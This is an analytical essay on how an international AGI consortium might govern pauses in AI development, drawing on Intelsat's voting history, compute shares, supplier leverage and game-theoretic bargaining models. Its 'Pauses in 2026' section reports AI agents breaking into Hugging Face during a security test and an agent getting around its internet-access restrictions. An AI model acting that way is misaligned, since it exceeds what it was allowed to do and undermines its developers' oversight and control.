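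The AGI project Forethought proposes would have nine founding members. The US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making chips. Forethought leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the project's approval. Non-members that did not try to train such models would get a share of the profits and could buy access to some of the project's AI. Members would cut off trade in AI with non-members that did try.

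Under Forethought's proposal, votes would be proportional to ownership. The US would hold 52 percent, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent together, an average of less than 2 percent each. Another 10 percent would be reserved for all countries that keep the rules, and the remaining 23 percent would be sold in stages. Companies could buy shares but not vote. Forethought gives the US a majority because it doubts the US would join otherwise.

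Governments have accepted unequal votes in joint technology projects before. ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor in France, gives the European Union about 45 percent of the votes and the US, China, Russia and its other members about 10 percent each. The budget needs unanimity, so even a member with 10 percent of the votes can block it. By contrast, the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor, has no weighted voting, and the US has never joined it. The voting rule may not be the main reason, since American senators have had other objections to the underlying treaty.

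### Who could order a pause

Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, but its draft treaty doesn't say who could order a pause. The treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for a list of major decisions, including choosing the company that builds AGI, deciding when to release a model, setting limits on the values that developers train into it, and enforcing the treaty. Everything else needs a simple majority.

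| If a pause counted as | Share of votes needed | Could the US order it alone? | Could the others order it without the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary decision | More than half | Yes, with 52 percent | No, they have 48 percent at most |
| A major decision | Two-thirds | No, it needs about 15 percentage points more | No |

So the US would have a formal veto over a pause in either case. Its informal veto would matter only under different voting rules, such as one vote per member or a US vote share of less than a third.

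The two-thirds rule might also restrain the US less than it appears to. If shares held by companies carried no votes and didn't count toward the total, and companies bought the whole 23 percent, the US would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, and could make major decisions alone. Forethought describes another safeguard, which would require at least two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, but leaves it out of the draft treaty. That safeguard would let any four of the nine founders block a major decision.

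The allies would have more control over the project's data centers than over its votes. Half of the data centers would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in all of them. If one leader could use a switch without the others' consent, New Zealand could stop work that it had no chance of stopping in a vote. Forethought doesn't say whether one leader would be enough, or how long a shutdown would last. The switches are meant to stop the US from seizing the project's data centers once it has AGI. But the US would physically control the half on its territory, and might be able to disable the switches there.

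Each founder would hold an encrypted part of the project's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. If engineers can make this work, decrypting the weights would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. If the US left, it would then need five other founders to agree before it could take the latest model with it. Otherwise, it would have to steal the model or train its own.

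Members could also agree on a pause in advance. The draft requires a policy, approved by two-thirds of the votes, on the safeguards AI development must have as it proceeds. That policy could require training to stop whenever a model fails a certain safety test. If restarting then took another two-thirds vote, the US would need allies to resume, much as whaling countries need three-quarters of the votes to lift the whaling ban. If the US wanted to keep its freedom of action, it would have good reason to resist such a clause during drafting.

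Forethought's draft treaty has no article on withdrawal. Forethought calls the treaty an interim arrangement, which members would replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. This idea, like much else in the draft, comes from Intelsat, the organization that set up the first global system of communications satellites.

### The satellite system the US could have built alone

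The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, but the US led in communications satellites. In 1960 AT&T, which ran most American telephone services, told the government it planned its own international system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), this was a main reason the US government stepped in. AT&T's satellites would have needed expensive ground stations and mostly served traffic between rich countries. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race and a system that reached developing countries before the Soviets did. In May 1961 he announced plans for a global satellite system in the same speech that proposed the Moon landing.

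A 1962 US law created COMSAT, a private company, to build a satellite system together with other countries. COMSAT later raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before there was any international agreement. The US had committed to a joint project without consulting its future partners and without a serious plan for how it would work.

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc to get the best terms they could. The US insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight, and it kept the talks out of the UN, where it expected developing countries to demand one vote per country. The original list of members in August 1964 had nineteen countries, including the Vatican. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the system covered the whole world in 1969,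 in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

The US had a very good alternative to Intelsat if it only wanted to put satellites in orbit, but a poor one if it wanted to win over other countries, because imposing a system on them would have defeated that purpose. It also needed other governments to allow ground stations on their territory and to agree on radio frequencies. The US shared control because it wanted something only a joint project could provide, not because its partners forced it to, so we should be careful about using Intelsat to predict how it would treat a joint AI project.

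### How Intelsat's members voted

The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists each member's share of the costs, which was also its share of the votes. Negotiators based these shares on estimates of international telephone traffic.

| Member | Votes, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
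| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |
| Twelve other European members | 9.9 |

Countries that joined later could take up to 17 percent in total, and everyone else's share shrank in proportion. The US share could therefore fall no lower than 83 percent of its initial 61 percent, or about 50.6 percent, which was still a majority. Forethought puts the initial US share at 60.1 percent, but that seems to be a slip, since 83 percent of 60.1 is less than 50.

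Members were supposed to seek unanimity and usually reached it. When they didn't, ordinary business needed only a majority of the votes, so the US could decide it alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, such as the choice of satellite and the approval of budgets, needed the American votes plus another 12.5. The US could block any of these, but it needed some European support to pass them, because Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 votes between them.

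Intelsat's designers put a time limit on that protection for the Europeans. For the first satellites, if members had not approved a budget, a contract or a launch within 60 days, the threshold fell from 12.5 to 8.5, the combined votes of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could together delay the program for two months, but they couldn't stop it if the other three sided with the US. This power to delay was the closest Intelsat came to a pause rule.

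On paper, a member could leave Intelsat just by giving three months' notice and paying its share of contracts already signed. In practice, only the US could have left and carried on with its own satellites. Members could freely use inventions that came out of Intelsat's contracts, but the treaty excluded rockets from this, and outside the Soviet Union only the US could launch a communications satellite.

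### How American influence declined

The Europeans accepted the 1964 terms on condition that members would negotiate a permanent agreement a few years later. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink by then, so the Europeans could hope for a better deal. The US was willing to give up long-run influence in return for a quick start and control over the most important early choice, the type of satellite. The permanent agreement was supposed to take effect by January 1970 but didn't until February 1973. The 1964 rules applied until then, so the delay favored the US.

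Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, recalled in an interview published by COMSAT History that the main question was whether to internationalize an organization that had been "very much a creature of the United States". Japan and Australia put together the compromise that led to an agreement.

The permanent rules are in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). Each member's votes on the board depended on how much it used the system, up to a limit of 40 percent. If a member's use would have entitled it to more, the other board members divided the excess equally. Substantive decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members, however few votes those supporters had.

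The second route is unusual because it limits a strong member's veto. With 40 percent of the votes, the US could stop the others from reaching two-thirds. But on a board of 25, any 22 members could still outvote it, so the US needed three other members to block a decision.

| | Intelsat, 1964 rules | Intelsat, 1973 rules | Forethought's AGI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes of the US | 61 percent, never below 50.6 | No more than 40 percent | 52 percent |
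| Votes needed for important decisions | The American votes plus 12.5, or 8.5 on some matters after 60 days | Two-thirds, or all but three board members | Two-thirds |
| Could the US block an important decision alone? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Could the US make an ordinary decision alone? | Yes | No | Yes |

The voting rule in the middle column might let members order a pause over the objection of the member with the most compute. But the US accepted that rule after nine years of control, when it had already deployed the technology the way it wanted.

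American influence then fell further as other countries used the system more. COMSAT cast the American votes, and by 1996 it had only 19 percent of the investment in Intelsat, according to the GAO, which audits government programs for Congress. That was still the largest share of any member.

The US also tried to keep other members from setting up their own systems. In 1965 it barred launches of rival communications satellites from American soil. The permanent agreement allowed regional systems after a review by all members, with one vote per country. In a document from the early 1970s, the US State Department held that the backers of a regional system would have to persuade two-thirds of the members that it would not seriously harm Intelsat. The US recognized that this reading limited its earlier promise to launch satellites for the Europeans. European governments responded to their dependence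 on American rockets by developing Ariane, which first flew in 1979. A European satellite organization was operating by the early 1980s.

The American commitment to a single system did not last either. According to Cowhey and Aronson's *The Great Satellite Shootout*, would-be competitors led by a small company, Orion, began challenging Intelsat and COMSAT in March 1983. Orion had no satellites and no known customers, but President Reagan approved competition in 1984. A US Senate report later argued that no competitor should have the advantages of an intergovernmental body, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

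Intelsat also had a dispute over the membership of China and Taiwan, the kind of dispute Forethought's plan tries to avoid. Taiwan belonged to Intelsat under the name Republic of China and gave notice in September 1976 that it was leaving. The People's Republic of China joined less than a year later.

A member's outside option can change quickly, and not always as the founders expect. At Intelsat, the other members caught up with the US, and the US accepted less control. If the American lead in AI grew instead, the US would have less reason than it had in 1964 to promise its partners better terms later.

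### Who has the computing power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman et al., 2025) covers 500 large computing clusters. As of March 2025, the US had about 75 percent of their total performance and China had 15 percent. The data cover perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, so these shares are rough estimates. If they are about right, and every country except China joined an AI consortium, the US would have about 88 percent of the members' computing power (75 of the remaining 85 percent).

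The American outside option looks much better measured by compute than by Forethought's figure of 52 percent of the votes. In such a consortium, a majority of countries that voted to pause could easily have only an eighth of the computing power.

A few companies own most of the American share. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centers and other equipment in 2026, up 77 percent from the year before. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest AI data center in operation. It uses about 946 megawatts.

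A member that left with few chips could start from open models, whose weights anyone can download. Open models are not far behind the best closed ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its index of general ability in September 2026. The best open model, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored 46.3, according to Xiaomi. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average.

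Open models make it easier for any member to leave, but they help members with little computing power less than they seem to, because running a model for millions of users and improving it both take a lot of computing power. Open models also help China, which is outside the founding group. If the members paused, countries outside the consortium could use open models to narrow the gap, so even members that favor a pause have a reason to keep it short.

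### What suppliers could withhold

Countries with little computing power still control parts of the AI chip supply chain that the US can't easily replace. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. To print the smallest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet light machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. ASML depends on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the US make almost all of the fast memory that AI chips require. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals that chip factories use.

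Forethought argues that the US depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. It suggests that they could threaten to cut off chips and machines, sell to China instead, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, or close their markets to American AI. They could also start a joint project, as European governments did with the aircraft maker Airbus. Forethought thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, because the allies would be asking little of the US. Similarly, Voeten's challenger gives way to a doubtful threat when the demand is small. But stopping AI development is a far larger demand than sharing some of the votes, so a threat strong enough to win the allies a place in the project may not be strong enough to make the US pause.

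The harm from a cutoff would depend on how long it lasted. Suppose the US has 88 units of compute, the other members have 12, and the world's stock normally doubles every year. The US then leaves, and all new chips go to the other members.

| Time since the US left | US | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 88 | 12 |
| Three months | 88 | 31 |
| One year | 88 | 112 |

The suppliers could hurt a member that expected to need years more work, but not one that expected to finish in a few months. The example also favors the suppliers, because the others would struggle to make AI chips without American designs, design software and manufacturing equipment. A cutoff might therefore stop new chips for everyone, including the US, and leave its 88 to 12 advantage unchanged.

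A cutoff would also badly hurt the suppliers. TSMC earns most of its revenue from North American customers. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the US for their defense, as do the Netherlands and Germany through NATO. ASML's machines contain American components, so the US government has influence over where ASML can sell them. The US has used controls like these for years to keep advanced chips and equipment from China. It is better placed than any of the suppliers to limit another country's outside option.

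Still, the suppliers could make leaving less attractive without stopping deliveries. They could promise a consortium first place in the queue, which Forethought lists as a reason for the US to join. If the US left, it would then have to wait longer for chips. This threat is more credible than a boycott because the suppliers could still sell everything they made, so they would lose little. But the most important supplier, Taiwan, would not be among the founders, and the US is trying to become less dependent on it. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona.

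### What governments control and what their companies control

The US government had a monopoly on American rockets in the early 1960s, but it does not own the chips used for AI. Companies held about 80 percent of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' data, up from 40 percent in 2019. An American president who threatened to leave a consortium and carry on alone would therefore depend on companies with their own plans and investors. These companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and would probably be glad to continue, but they might not want to work for the government.

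A vote to pause would apply to these companies only through their home governments. Even if the US government agreed to the pause, it would need legal authority to impose it on its companies, which Congress might have to provide. A company could also challenge an order to pause in court, as conservation groups challenged the American agreement on Japanese whaling.

The members of Intelsat's governing committee were governments or the telecommunications bodies they chose. The US chose COMSAT, a private company, which cast 61 percent of the votes, subject to whatever control American law gave the government. The president appointed three of COMSAT's fifteen directors, while six represented telephone and telegraph companies and six represented public shareholders. Forethought's draft denies votes to companies, but the companies hired to build AGI would know far more about the work than the governments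 voting on it. Stone found that the US got its way at the IMF partly because it was better informed than other members, and these companies could have the same advantage.

Who could leave also depends on where the data centers are. The United Arab Emirates is building a very large data center complex with OpenAI and other American companies. The Emirates controls the land and the electricity, the companies run the machines, and the American government decides whether they can export the chips. If the US left a consortium, both the US and the Emirates might claim such a site, and each could make it useless to the other.

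### Pauses in 2026

So far, AI companies have made every decision to pause themselves. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then stopped one type of training for its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after similar incidents, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

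On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models and would resume only when confident in new safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

These pauses followed accidents, and the companies could end them when they liked. Anthropic had promised for years to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company that pauses while the others continue loses ground to them, like an oil producer that cuts output alone.

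In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and governments to cooperate on the pace of AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, according to ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that a general slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported. Meta is one of the four largest spenders on data centers, so a voluntary pause without it would leave out a lot of computing power.

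The US government has not taken up the idea. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press, it commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary. Trump said the same day that he would never "stifle" AI.

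China has a say in any pause meant to hold worldwide because, together with the US, it had about 90 percent of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' data. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the US announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. The US called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

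## What each view predicts for a vote to pause AI development

Comparing the four views on a pause vote requires a hypothetical case. The one below follows the approach of Voeten's model, but the case and its numbers were invented for this reference.

### One vote in ten

Ten states belong to a consortium and have one vote each. A two-thirds majority, or seven votes, can order a pause in training new models. Member A holds 60 percent of the compute and wants no pause. Eight members want a full pause. The tenth votes with A but has few chips and will accept any outcome.

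Suppose policies range from 0 (no pause) to 1 (the full pause, lasting a year), so that 0.25 is a three-month pause. A's loss is the length of the pause, and the eight's loss is how much shorter it is than the year they wanted.

A can leave and keep training, but it would lose the other members' money, researchers and chip supplies, along with some of their goodwill. Call this loss *c*. The eight could still pause without A, but that would be worth less to them because A has the most compute and would keep training. Call the value of their pause *d* (unrelated to the discount factor in the earlier voting examples). A will accept any pause no longer than *c*, and the eight prefer any pause longer than *d* to losing A.

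The predictions also depend on the assumption that the members can order only the full pause by vote. A shorter pause needs A's agreement on terms such as which of its training runs may continue and who inspects them.

If *c* is 1 or more, A stays and obeys. Leaving would be at least as bad for A as sitting out the year, so the eight can ignore its threat to leave, even though A has 60 percent of the compute.

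When *c* is less than 1, A will leave if the others order the full pause. Suppose A would lose 0.3 by leaving (*c* = 0.3) and the eight would then be left with a pause worth 0.1 (*d* = 0.1). Both sides would do better with any pause between 0.1 and 0.3 of a year, or about five weeks to three and a half months, than if A left. So the eight settle for much less than the year they have the votes to order.

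If *d* is larger than *c*, no such compromise exists. With *d* at 0.4 and *c* at 0.3, the eight would rather pause without A than accept the longest pause A would agree to, so they order the full pause and A leaves.

| What A loses by leaving (*c*) | What a pause without A is worth (*d*) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Any amount | A stays and obeys the full pause |
| Less than 1 | Less than *c* | A shorter pause, between *d* and *c* |
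| Less than 1 | More than *c* | The eight pause and A leaves |

The value of *d* depends on more than A's share of the compute. If the danger grows with the total amount of training, stopping the other 40 percent might be worth nearly 0.4. If the danger comes mainly from the most advanced model, which A would still build, *d* would be close to 0. *d* could be negative if the eight feared falling behind A more than they valued their own pause. They would then keep training if A left, and the bargaining range would run from 0 to *c*. A can prevent the pause only if *d* is negative. If *d* is 0.1, A can shorten the pause but not prevent it.

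### What happens while the members argue

Where the members settle within the range depends partly on what happens during the talks. Suppose training continues until seven members vote to stop it. A then has what it wants while they negotiate, so it can refuse any long pause and offer the eight just enough to keep them from ordering a full one. They settle on 0.1, which is no better for the eight than losing A.

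Now suppose the members agreed in advance that training stops automatically when a model reaches some threshold, and restarts only if seven of them vote to restart it. A and its ally have two votes, so the other eight can withhold theirs while A's machines stand idle. The eight concede only enough to keep A from leaving, and the members settle on 0.3. A is in the same position as Voeten's superpower, which dislikes the status quo and gets no more from a deal than it would from acting alone.

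| What happens during the talks | Who can afford to wait | Pause agreed | A's loss | The eight's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training continues until seven vote to stop it | A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Training stops at a threshold until seven vote to restart it | The eight | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| No deal, and A leaves | – | – | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The default triples the length of the pause without changing anyone's votes, chips or alternatives. It can't give the eight more than 0.3, because A can leave under either rule.

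The default would matter much less if the members could vote for a pause of any length. The eight could then order a pause of three and a half months, and A would obey because leaving would be no better for it. This works only if A trusts them not to order another pause as soon as the first one ends.

The eight may also think that A is bluffing, and that *c* is really more than 1. If they order the full pause, they get 1 if A is bluffing and 0.1 if it is not. With a 10 percent chance of a bluff, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so they will refuse a pause of five weeks. Once the chance is above about 22 percent, the gamble is worth more than 0.3, the most A would accept, and the talks fail. Voeten's challenger took the same gamble only above 43 percent. The eight take it at a lower chance because they would gain so much if A were bluffing. A government that had recently left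 several organizations, as the US has, would be easier to believe.

An automatic stop also becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause agreed by two countries, one of them six months behind the other. Both keep installing chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. At the start, the lagging country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the level at which the leader stopped, but after two years it would need less than six. This leaves the leader less time to react, so it has to monitor more closely, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. In Gan's example this happens after about 19 months. Joint safety research extends the period to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never works. Gan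 chose the inputs for illustration, so the directions of these effects are more informative than the dates.

A is the leader in the example, but its chips would pile up too, and its gain from leaving would grow each month. If *c* started at 0.3 and fell by 0.02 a month, it would reach 0.1 after ten months. From then on, the eight would rather pause without A than accept anything A would offer. The threshold therefore gives them an advantage only for a limited time.

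### When the strongest member wants the pause

Now suppose A wants the full pause and the other nine want none. A has only one of the seven votes it needs, but it can switch off its own machines. Suppose a shutdown is worth as much to A as a joint pause of 0.2, because the others carry on with their 40 percent, and sets the others back as much as a joint pause of 0.5. Both sides then prefer any joint pause between 0.2 and 0.5 to a shutdown by A. Training continues while they negotiate, so the nine are in no hurry and would offer about 0.2. A would then get a pause of about ten weeks despite having one vote in ten.

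If the nine could quickly rent machines elsewhere, a shutdown by A might set them back only 0.1. They would refuse a joint pause of 0.2, and A would have to pause alone. An automatic threshold wouldn't help A either, because keeping training stopped takes four votes and the nine have more than enough votes to restart it.

A's threat also has to be credible, meaning that A would rather pause alone than keep training. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds conditions under which a leading country would pause alone. In its model, two countries each choose between pausing and racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In the case called "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears losing control of the technology and expects to stay ahead anyway. The other country is less afraid, sees a small chance of overtaking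 the leader, and races.

Gan gives a reason why the leader might stay ahead for a while after it stops. In the model's starting scenario, the country behind gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. These ideas gradually run out when the leader stops, so closing a six-month gap takes a year. But members of a consortium would probably share their research, and the other nine might start out level with A. If A then stopped, it would lose its lead almost at once, so it would be less willing to stop alone.

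### Where the four views disagree

The example extends Voeten's reasoning to a case he did not study. On this reading, A's compute matters only through *c* and *d*. A government that had 60 percent of the chips but depended heavily on foreign suppliers would have to obey, while one that had 30 percent but could manage alone would get a shorter pause.

Stone would expect A to act before anyone voted. It might persuade the consortium's director that a worrying test result was a mistake, or have its largest training run classified as safety research. The others would let this pass if A obeyed most other decisions. In the earlier example of ten decisions a year, the weaker members got 90 from the nine ordinary decisions and could get 40 without the strong state, so they would tolerate losing up to 50 from an override. But members who thought further training risked a catastrophe would put the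 loss far higher. The exchange Stone describes is therefore least likely to hold on the decision A cares about most.

In Maggi and Morelli's model, A obeys if the consortium's future is worth more to it than training now, so *c* is the sum of the benefits that A expects from membership. Suppose these are worth 0.1 a year. If A expects ten more years of cooperation, *c* is about 1 and it obeys. If it thinks that someone will win the race within three years, *c* is 0.3 and it leaves, even though it has the same chips in both cases. The founders should be able to foresee that A might leave, so they would give it a veto or limit votes to matters on which it had little to lose, rather than give ten members one vote each and expect A to obey.

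In Kleine's account, the outcome depends on whether the pause would cause A's government real trouble at home, as it might if much of the country's pension savings were in shares of AI companies. In that case, the other members would delay or soften the pause even if A had no good alternative to staying. If A merely wanted to win the AI race, they would outvote it. This account also suggests that a small member would get an exemption more easily than A, because exempting a state with 1 percent of the compute would barely weaken the pause. Voeten's reasoning suggests that A would get one more easily.

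| | A could not manage outside, but a pause would cause a crisis at home | A would do well outside and faces no crisis at home |
|---|---|---|
| Voeten | A obeys the full pause | A gets a shorter pause or leaves |
| Stone | A obeys, since the others don't fear its exit | A gets its way quietly, if it seldom asks |
| Maggi and Morelli | A obeys if it expects to need the consortium for years | A disobeys unless the rules give it a veto |
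| Kleine | The others soften or delay the pause | The others outvote A |

In the left column, Kleine's prediction differs from the other three. In the right column, those three all predict that A would escape the full pause, but by different means. On Voeten's view, we would expect to see a public threat and a compromise; on Stone's, a proposal that changed before the meeting; and on Maggi and Morelli's, a veto in the treaty.

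### Votes and thresholds

Published plans for limiting AI have begun to use research on international agreements, though mostly not the research on strong members. Gan uses work on environmental treaties that members have an interest in keeping without outside enforcement. Forethought uses Intelsat's voting rules. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses a study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau of how treaties let members withdraw. Finke imagines an agreement between the NATO countries and China to limit the compute used to train any one AI, and asks how the agreement should end.

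Finke comes close to discussing informal vetoes in one passage. Some proposals would lift the limit only once a joint global AI project existed. Finke notes that if the project required a particular country's participation, that country would have considerable influence over keeping the limit in force, because it could stay away. This gives a strong state that wants a pause more power than A has in the reversed example. That power depends entirely on how the drafters word the clause.

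With weighted votes, A and its one ally could formally block a pause even if A held less than a third of the votes. Suppose the nine other members split the remaining votes equally. The eight that want a pause then hold eight-ninths of the remainder, which reaches two-thirds of all votes only if A has 25 percent or less. With 30 percent, A could not block a pause alone but could with its ally. *Optimising the decision threshold*, a paper on the IMF's Board of Governors, makes the general point that a country's real voting power can differ from its share of the votes and changes with the majority required.

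*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) describes how to choose the required majority so that members' real power matches their intended shares. In the example, drafters could leave A with 30 percent of the votes and lower the required majority to 60 percent. The eight, who hold about 62 percent, could then order a pause. Lowering the majority would not help under Forethought's plan, which gives the US more than half of the votes.

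A formal veto would still not reduce the pause to nothing. It would stop the eight from giving A orders, but they could refuse to train models themselves. If losing their help hurt A as much as leaving would, the members would again bargain between 0.1 and 0.3.

Rules about what happens by default may matter more than vote shares, and a single treaty can contain defaults that favor different sides. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. The US and China would lead it through a two-member council. The treaty would indefinitely ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some freely available models have already exceeded.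 Inspectors from both countries would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before they start, while smaller runs would need no approval. No training above 10²² operations would happen until both countries agreed, which favors whichever country wants less training.

The emergency rule in the same draft favors the other side. The head of the treaty's technical body can tighten the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Either member can refuse, so a government that dislikes the new limits can withhold approval until they lapse.

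The drawback of a standing limit is that a minority can keep it in place. In the example, four of the ten members could keep training stopped after the other six had decided it was safe, much as a minority has protected the whaling ban. In response, Finke proposes ending the limit after five years. A new organization would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing it, and if the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. But as the date approached, A would have less reason to make concessions. Finke also expects companies that are confident the limit won't be extended to spend the last months preparing to train larger models.

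### Who decides that a model is dangerous

Stone's ranking would favor judges, but a court would struggle to decide within days whether a new model was dangerous. AI proposals therefore usually rely on technical officials. Scher and colleagues let their technical body pause any approved training run that shows worrying abilities or behavior. The council appoints and can dismiss the head of that body, and each council member can veto its decisions. Stone would expect a strong member to use this control privately, so the public would see only that the officials had found no reason to pause.

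Finke considers a council of experts that would have to approve any loosening of the limit. Governments might disagree with the experts about which dangers matter, and might not sign a treaty that let the experts decide. A narrower technical test would leave less to judgment, but companies would work to pass it whether or not their models were safe. In one test that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a pause had required only the first test, training would have restarted before the public found these failures.

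A trigger that anyone can measure, such as the compute used in a training run, leaves little for A to influence but tracks the danger poorly. A trigger based on a model's behavior tracks the danger better, but A's experts would have the most influence over how it is judged. Kleine's work suggests letting a member that favors the pause decide on exemptions, since the other members would trust its recommendation to exempt A.

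### Making it harder to leave

All the results in the example change if leaving becomes less attractive, and a notice period may be the simplest way to make it so. If A had to observe the pause during the 12 months' notice that Scher and colleagues require, it would have paused for the whole year before it could leave, so it would gain nothing by leaving.

Finke recommends a four-month notice period. A would lose 0.33 during that period and 0.3 by leaving, or 0.63 in total. The eight would get four months of a full pause and eight months without A, worth 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.1, or about 0.4. The bargaining range would move from 0.1–0.3 to 0.4–0.63, or roughly five to seven and a half months. Finke chose a short period so that members could leave in time if a country outside the treaty started to catch up, since the fastest large data center so far took about four months to build. A longer notice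 period would do more to keep A in the treaty, but it would also delay members with a good reason to leave.

Scher and colleagues go much further and would require a country to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips before leaving. Other members could still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence. Forethought also lists cyberattacks and strikes on data centers among the threats other countries might make against an American project. If A really gave up its chips, it could not train anything outside and *c* would be well above 1. But a government that left to keep training would hardly hand them over. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the sanctions it faced. They suggest that the US and China could install switches in each other's data centers that would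 let either country permanently shut down the other's data centers without its cooperation.

The strongest member would have to agree to all this when the treaty was drafted, and Finke warns that a government with too little freedom becomes more likely to break the agreement. Bednar's advice to make exit unattractive is easier to follow while no one knows which member will lead. Once A has 60 percent of the compute, the others may have to offer it something in return, such as payments for the time its machines stand idle.

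### Objections

The example assumes that A never changes its mind, but governments that saw an AI do something frightening might want a pause themselves. Roussel and colleagues' model supports this, since both countries come to prefer pausing once they think that losing control of AI would be much worse than losing the race. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. If A in the example came to want a six-month pause (0.5), it would accept one of up to 0.8, which is 0.3 longer than it wanted. Finke points to nuclear weapons as a precedent, because fear of war led governments to accept inspections that they would otherwise have found intrusive.

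Roussel and colleagues also find that racing is most attractive when two countries are nearly level, and that a clear leader has more reason to pause. If that is right, the member with 60 percent of the compute may not be the one to object. However, their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and their evidence that governments are becoming more worried comes mostly from public letters and opinion polls. Fear can also lead a government to oppose a pause if it decides that only its own lead will keep it safe.

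Another objection is that A is not a single actor, because companies own most of the chips. A government might vote for a pause, and its companies might then evade it by training models abroad. Scher and colleagues propose making each government responsible for everyone on its territory and allowing groups of more than 16 advanced chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) only in monitored facilities. But companies could also weaken A's threat to leave. They sell services and buy equipment in the other members' countries, so they might press their government to stay. In that case *c* would be higher than the government's speeches suggested.

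The evidence behind the four views may also be a poor guide to AI, because a government that lost a vote on whaling or an argument about a loan could try again the next year. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips that can enforce rules by themselves, considers a case in which breaking an agreement for even a short time would give one side a decisive advantage. Agreements that rely only on checking for violations would then be unstable, because the other parties would discover a violation too late to respond. In the example, *c* would be below 0, since A would be better off leaving however short the pause was.

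But the whaling countries did not expect the whaling that others wanted to stop to harm them. If the eight are right about the danger, A would suffer from it too, wherever it trained its models. If A believes them, it has a reason to obey that Japan never had.
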